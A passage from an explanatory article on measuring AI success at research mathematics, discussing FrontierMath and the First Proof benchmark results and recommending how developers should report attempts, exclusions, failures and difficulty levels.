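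Some of the problems may have no solution, because the object doesn't exist or is too large for the program to check. Epoch AI guesses that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, are unsolvable for these reasons. By that guess, if models eventually solved 30 problems out of 100, they would have solved between 33% and 50% of the solvable ones.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think solved none of the 14 problems in the pilot version. They could usually solve easier variants with known answers, so they understood the problems. On the real problems, they sometimes recognised that the question was open and gave up. OpenAI's October prompt, which included an instruction to solve the problem anyway, may have helped prevent this.

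For the full version, launched in July 2026, Epoch AI runs each model four times per problem, with a limit of one million output tokens per run. Four failures are only weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. The token limit is also at the bottom of the range of 1 to 20 million that Leech and colleagues estimate for an average OpenAI success. A model that fails under this limit might succeed with OpenAI's October budget.

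When a model solves a problem, Epoch AI removes it from the set, since later models could look up the answer. As with adversarial filtering, the remaining problems are harder on average, so a later model would tend to score lower than an equally good model tested on the full set. Epoch AI sensibly doesn't report percentage scores for individual models. The set can still show what share of the problems in each original tier AI models have solved so far.

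Epoch AI also published in advance the reasons it might discount a solution. For example, a person might have supplied the main idea, an overlooked paper might already have contained most of the answer, or a developer might have used a supercomputer to search for an object that was meant to require insight to find. Setting out these reasons beforehand makes it harder to dismiss or exaggerate a success once the result is known.

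### First Proof

First Proof, a project led by mathematicians, uses problems that researchers have solved but not published, so each problem has a solution that models cannot find online. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four AI systems on ten such problems, published in June 2026.

Each contributor had to supply a proof of at most eight pages and write down in advance what was new about it and how hard the problem had been. In April the contributors tried their problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two problems at this stage because their answers followed quickly from existing papers. No model solved any of the ten problems in the final set.

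This is a mild form of adversarial filtering. We can estimate its effect because the organisers reported the two problems they had dropped. A system that solved seven of the ten remaining problems would have scored 75% instead of 70% if they had kept those two and it had solved both.

The systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that academic teams built by combining publicly available models. The organisers ran the tests themselves. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer without human help, with no limit on tokens. A technical fault kept one system from answering one problem, which left 39 answers.

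Two or three experts graded each answer without knowing which system had written it. They rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a reject. An answer passed if it received either of the top two ratings. The experts considered a mistake minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without another review.

At least one system gave a passing answer to seven of the ten problems. On two others, the best answer needed major revisions. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best single system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five. The scores are ranges because some answers were on the border between minor and major revisions.

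The system from Zurich and Aarhus was also built on ChatGPT, but it could query Claude and Gemini when it got stuck. Its higher score therefore reflects extra work and help from other models as well as ChatGPT's own ability. Some wrong answers cost almost $1,000 to produce.

Ten problems are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Seven successes out of ten give a 95% interval from 35% to 93%, even if we treat the problems as a random sample of similar ones. But with the full list of results, readers can compare the outcomes with the contributors' accounts of difficulty, which they couldn't do from a count of successes alone.

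No system made substantial progress on problem 4, in geometry, which had taken its author about two weeks of part-time work. One system solved problem 5, on random processes, with a new approach, although its authors had needed four to five weeks. Three systems solved problem 2, a variant of a question about Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years. Richard Schwartz had worked on the original question off and on for about four years, and all three systems adapted his published solution. The time people need to solve a problem is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty for AI if a similar proof is already in the literature.

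The 70% success rate in First Proof isn't comparable with OpenAI's 9.3%. First Proof asked for short proofs of statements that experts had already proved, while OpenAI's pool of problems had no such guarantee. First Proof also counted a problem as solved if any of four systems passed. First Proof's figure is easier to interpret, though, because anyone can read the ten problems and see which ones the systems failed.

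### What a report should state

The advisory group that OpenAI set up in September urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computation behind their mathematical results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Calculating a success rate also requires a record of everything the model tried.

The developer should fix the pool of problems before the first attempt, and explain where the problems came from and why it chose them. If it doesn't want competitors to see its targets, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code computed from the list that changes if the list does. When it later publishes the list itself, outsiders can check that it hasn't removed the failures.

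Developers should report how many problems they excluded and why. They might drop a problem because the statement was wrong, because someone else solved it first, or because the answer was already in print. They should apply the same rules whether or not the model solved the problem. Otherwise they might search the literature carefully only after a success, or look for mistakes in the question only after a failure.

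A report of success rates should give the number of attempts at each problem, the effort spent on failures as well as successes, the limit on each attempt, and any human help. If the developer moved resources towards promising problems, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes, it should report that work separately from attempts with a fixed budget.

The developer also has to define what counts as a solution before grading. The report should give separate totals for full solutions, special cases and partial progress, and state how many of the original problems (4,000, say) each total covers. A computer-checked proof settles whether the formal statement is true, but an expert still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. Someone also has to search for earlier solutions, as the Erdős problems episode showed.

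Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI companies rarely disclose the approaches that didn't work, although dead ends often lead to later discoveries. A developer that can't publish every failed attempt can still publish the number of failures at each level of difficulty. Experts should rate each problem's difficulty before the model attempts it, because a problem tends to look easier once solved.

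The table shows how this might look for a made-up model that tries 1,000 problems one year. The next year, the developer tests an equally good model on 1,000 new problems, more of which are hard.

| Estimated difficulty | First year: solved / attempted | Second year: solved / attempted | Success rate in both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 120 / 600 | 40 / 200 | 20% |
| Hard | 30 / 300 | 30 / 300 | 10% |
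| Very hard | 2 / 80 | 5 / 200 | 2.5% |
| Extreme | 0 / 20 | 0 / 300 | 0% |
| All problems | 152 / 1,000 | 75 / 1,000 | 15.2%, then 7.5% |

The overall success rate halves, although the model is no worse at any difficulty level. The number of attempts also affects how to interpret a success rate of zero. After 20 failures on extreme problems, the true success rate at that level could plausibly be as high as 14%, but after 300 failures it could plausibly be no higher than about 1%. A list of the 152 problems solved in the first year and the 75 solved in the second would omit the success rates by level and the number of attempts, and a reader might well conclude that AI had become worse at mathematics.
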